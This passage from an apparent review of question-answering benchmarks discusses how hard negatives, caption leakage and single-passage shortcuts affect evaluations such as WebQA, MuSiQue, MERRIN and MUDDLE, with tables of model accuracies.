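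One recommendation is to test models on large and varied collections of evidence. If 50 passages describe diagnoses, the word "diagnosed" no longer points to just one of them. Hard negatives have the same effect in a shorter list if they contain the kind of answer the question asks for. WebQA uses passages that share many words with the question, but these don't necessarily contain that kind of answer.

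MuSiQue, a later benchmark, changes the questions instead. It joins single-step questions into chains and keeps a chain only if a model can't answer a later step without the result of the earlier one. For example, it would reject the invented question "When did the architect of the Torvick bridge die?" if a model could answer "When did [blank] die?" from the candidate passages. A model could do this if only one passage gave a date of death.

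Zheng and colleagues report results on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but these are weak evidence about whether the remedy works. With one retrieved sentence instead of five, Llama 3 8B kept 80% of its F1 on HotpotQA and 74% on MuSiQue. We would expect a lower share on MuSiQue if the remedy works. However, the model's F1 on MuSiQue was only 24.7 even with five sentences, and the retriever found far fewer of the gold sentences on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA.

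*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models on 100 HotpotQA questions. Half were "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other, and half compared two named things. The study grouped the answers by whether the retriever had found both gold paragraphs.

| HotpotQA questions | Both paragraphs found | Accuracy with both | Accuracy otherwise |
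|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 22% of questions | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Comparison | 86% of questions | 95.3% | 71.4% |

The models answered about a third of the bridge questions without complete evidence. One paragraph may have been enough, or the models may have learned the answer in training. The 71.4% for comparison questions is less informative because it comes from only seven questions, and comparison questions often have just two plausible answers.

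The second paragraph still mattered for many bridge questions. Jonah and colleagues used links between names to retrieve up to two extra chunks of text. This raised the share of questions with both paragraphs from 22% to 46%, and average accuracy from 48.5% to 65.5%. The same step raised accuracy on comparison questions by only 1 point, so the benefit probably came from the missing evidence and not just from having more text.

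To estimate the single-passage shortcut in WebQA, a tester could run a model with no passages, with each gold passage alone, and with both. The estimate would be the share of questions that the model answers with one passage but not with none. The run without passages is necessary because GPT-3 answered 42.8% of the text questions from their wording and its own knowledge.

### Image questions that text can answer

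An image question fails in a similar way if the answer also appears in a caption or nearby text. Jonah and colleagues examined this with questions about figures and tables in scientific documents. For 1,000 pages from the PubLayNet collection, a language model wrote 35 questions from machine-written captions and 35 from the pictures. The team searched the text for each answer. Of the 34 caption-based questions they could check, 25 had the answer in the caption, while none of the picture-based questions did.

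| Model | Caption-based, text only | Caption-based, with images | Picture-based, text only | Picture-based, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 37.1% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.0% | 31.4% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1% | 25.7% | 0% | 8.6% |

A builder who wrote questions from captions would therefore report much higher scores with images, even though some of the answers were available without them. But the table exaggerates the effect of the captions, because the picture-based questions were also harder. Two-thirds of them asked for the value in a table cell, compared with one of the 35 caption-based questions. The models also received only the search tool's top-ranked picture, which was the right one for only 22.9% of the picture-based questions. Even with perfect vision, they couldn't have read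 the answer from the right picture for the rest.

In SPIQA, a second collection, made up of computer science papers, the text gave away some answers even though the questions were written from pictures. Of 35 questions, 5 had the answer in the caption and 4 had it elsewhere in the paper. On the remaining 26, each model got two or three right from text alone and no more than two right with images. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they do show that checking the text for answers doesn't rule out guessing or prior knowledge.

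*MERRIN*, the open-web benchmark, uses a more thorough check. Its builders split each question into smaller ones and tried to answer them with text-only searches. They then searched again with the known answer included, which can find pages that an ordinary search would miss. They accepted a question only if at least one of its parts could not be answered with either search. In the first round of review, which also checked clarity, difficulty and correctness, they rejected 39.5% of the proposed questions, though they later fixed nearly half of these.

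Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of *MERRIN*'s 162 questions without searching at all. It reached 40.1% with tools for searching text, images, audio and video, and 47.7% when given the gold evidence. The check reduces the chance that someone can look up the answer in text, but the other parts of a question may narrow the possibilities enough for a model to guess. The check also can't stop a model from using facts it learned in training.

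WebQA's image questions need a similar check because every image comes with a description, which may contain the answer even though annotators had instructions to base it on the picture. Searching the descriptions and passages for the answer's keywords would catch many colours and numbers, but it wouldn't work for yes/no questions. For those, a tester would have to run a model with all the text and none of the pictures.

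### Hard and random distractors in longer documents

If a model needs the evidence, hard negatives should make its task harder than random distractors do. A fair comparison must keep the question and the amount of material the same. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 270 questions about 85 long documents. It presents each question with its source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, and with two or four random documents added.

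The team found hard negatives by searching for documents on the same topic. A language model removed candidates that seemed to contain the answer, and people checked the rest. They reviewed 274 items and still marked 42 for repair, for problems such as leaked answers or duplicate distractors. The random distractors are hard negatives from other questions, so they come from the same searches and have similar lengths. This prevents a model from recognising them by how the team collected them.

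Luo and colleagues prepared every combination as extracted text, page images and PDF files, but tested distractors only as text. Several documents together often exceeded the limits on image and PDF requests.

| Model | Source alone | Two hard | Two random | Four hard | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
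| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Hard negatives lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random documents did, a difference of 8 to 11 questions. The combined difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The other models' results were mixed. Gemini scored higher with four hard negatives than with four random documents, and Grok scored higher with two hard negatives than with two random ones. The hard negatives also made the text about 11% longer with two distractors and about 6% longer with four, so topic similarity may not explain all of GPT-5-mini's loss.

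Hard negatives may still be important when a system has to find its own sources, despite the small effect. In MUDDLE, the model has to find the answer among at most five documents, which always include the right one. WebQA's distractors also make it harder to select the gold sources.

With the source document alone, GPT-5-mini scored 80.4% from both page images and PDF files, slightly more than from extracted text. Gemini followed the same pattern, while Grok did better with page images but worse with PDFs, which it received only as extracted text. The form of the document matters, but these results provide little evidence about photographs, because Luo and colleagues kept only questions that text and tables could answer. The experiments did not test whether a similar-looking photograph misleads a model more than a random one. WebQA would suit that test because each image question comes with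 only about 17 images, while a source document and its distractors in MUDDLE typically run to more than 80 pages.
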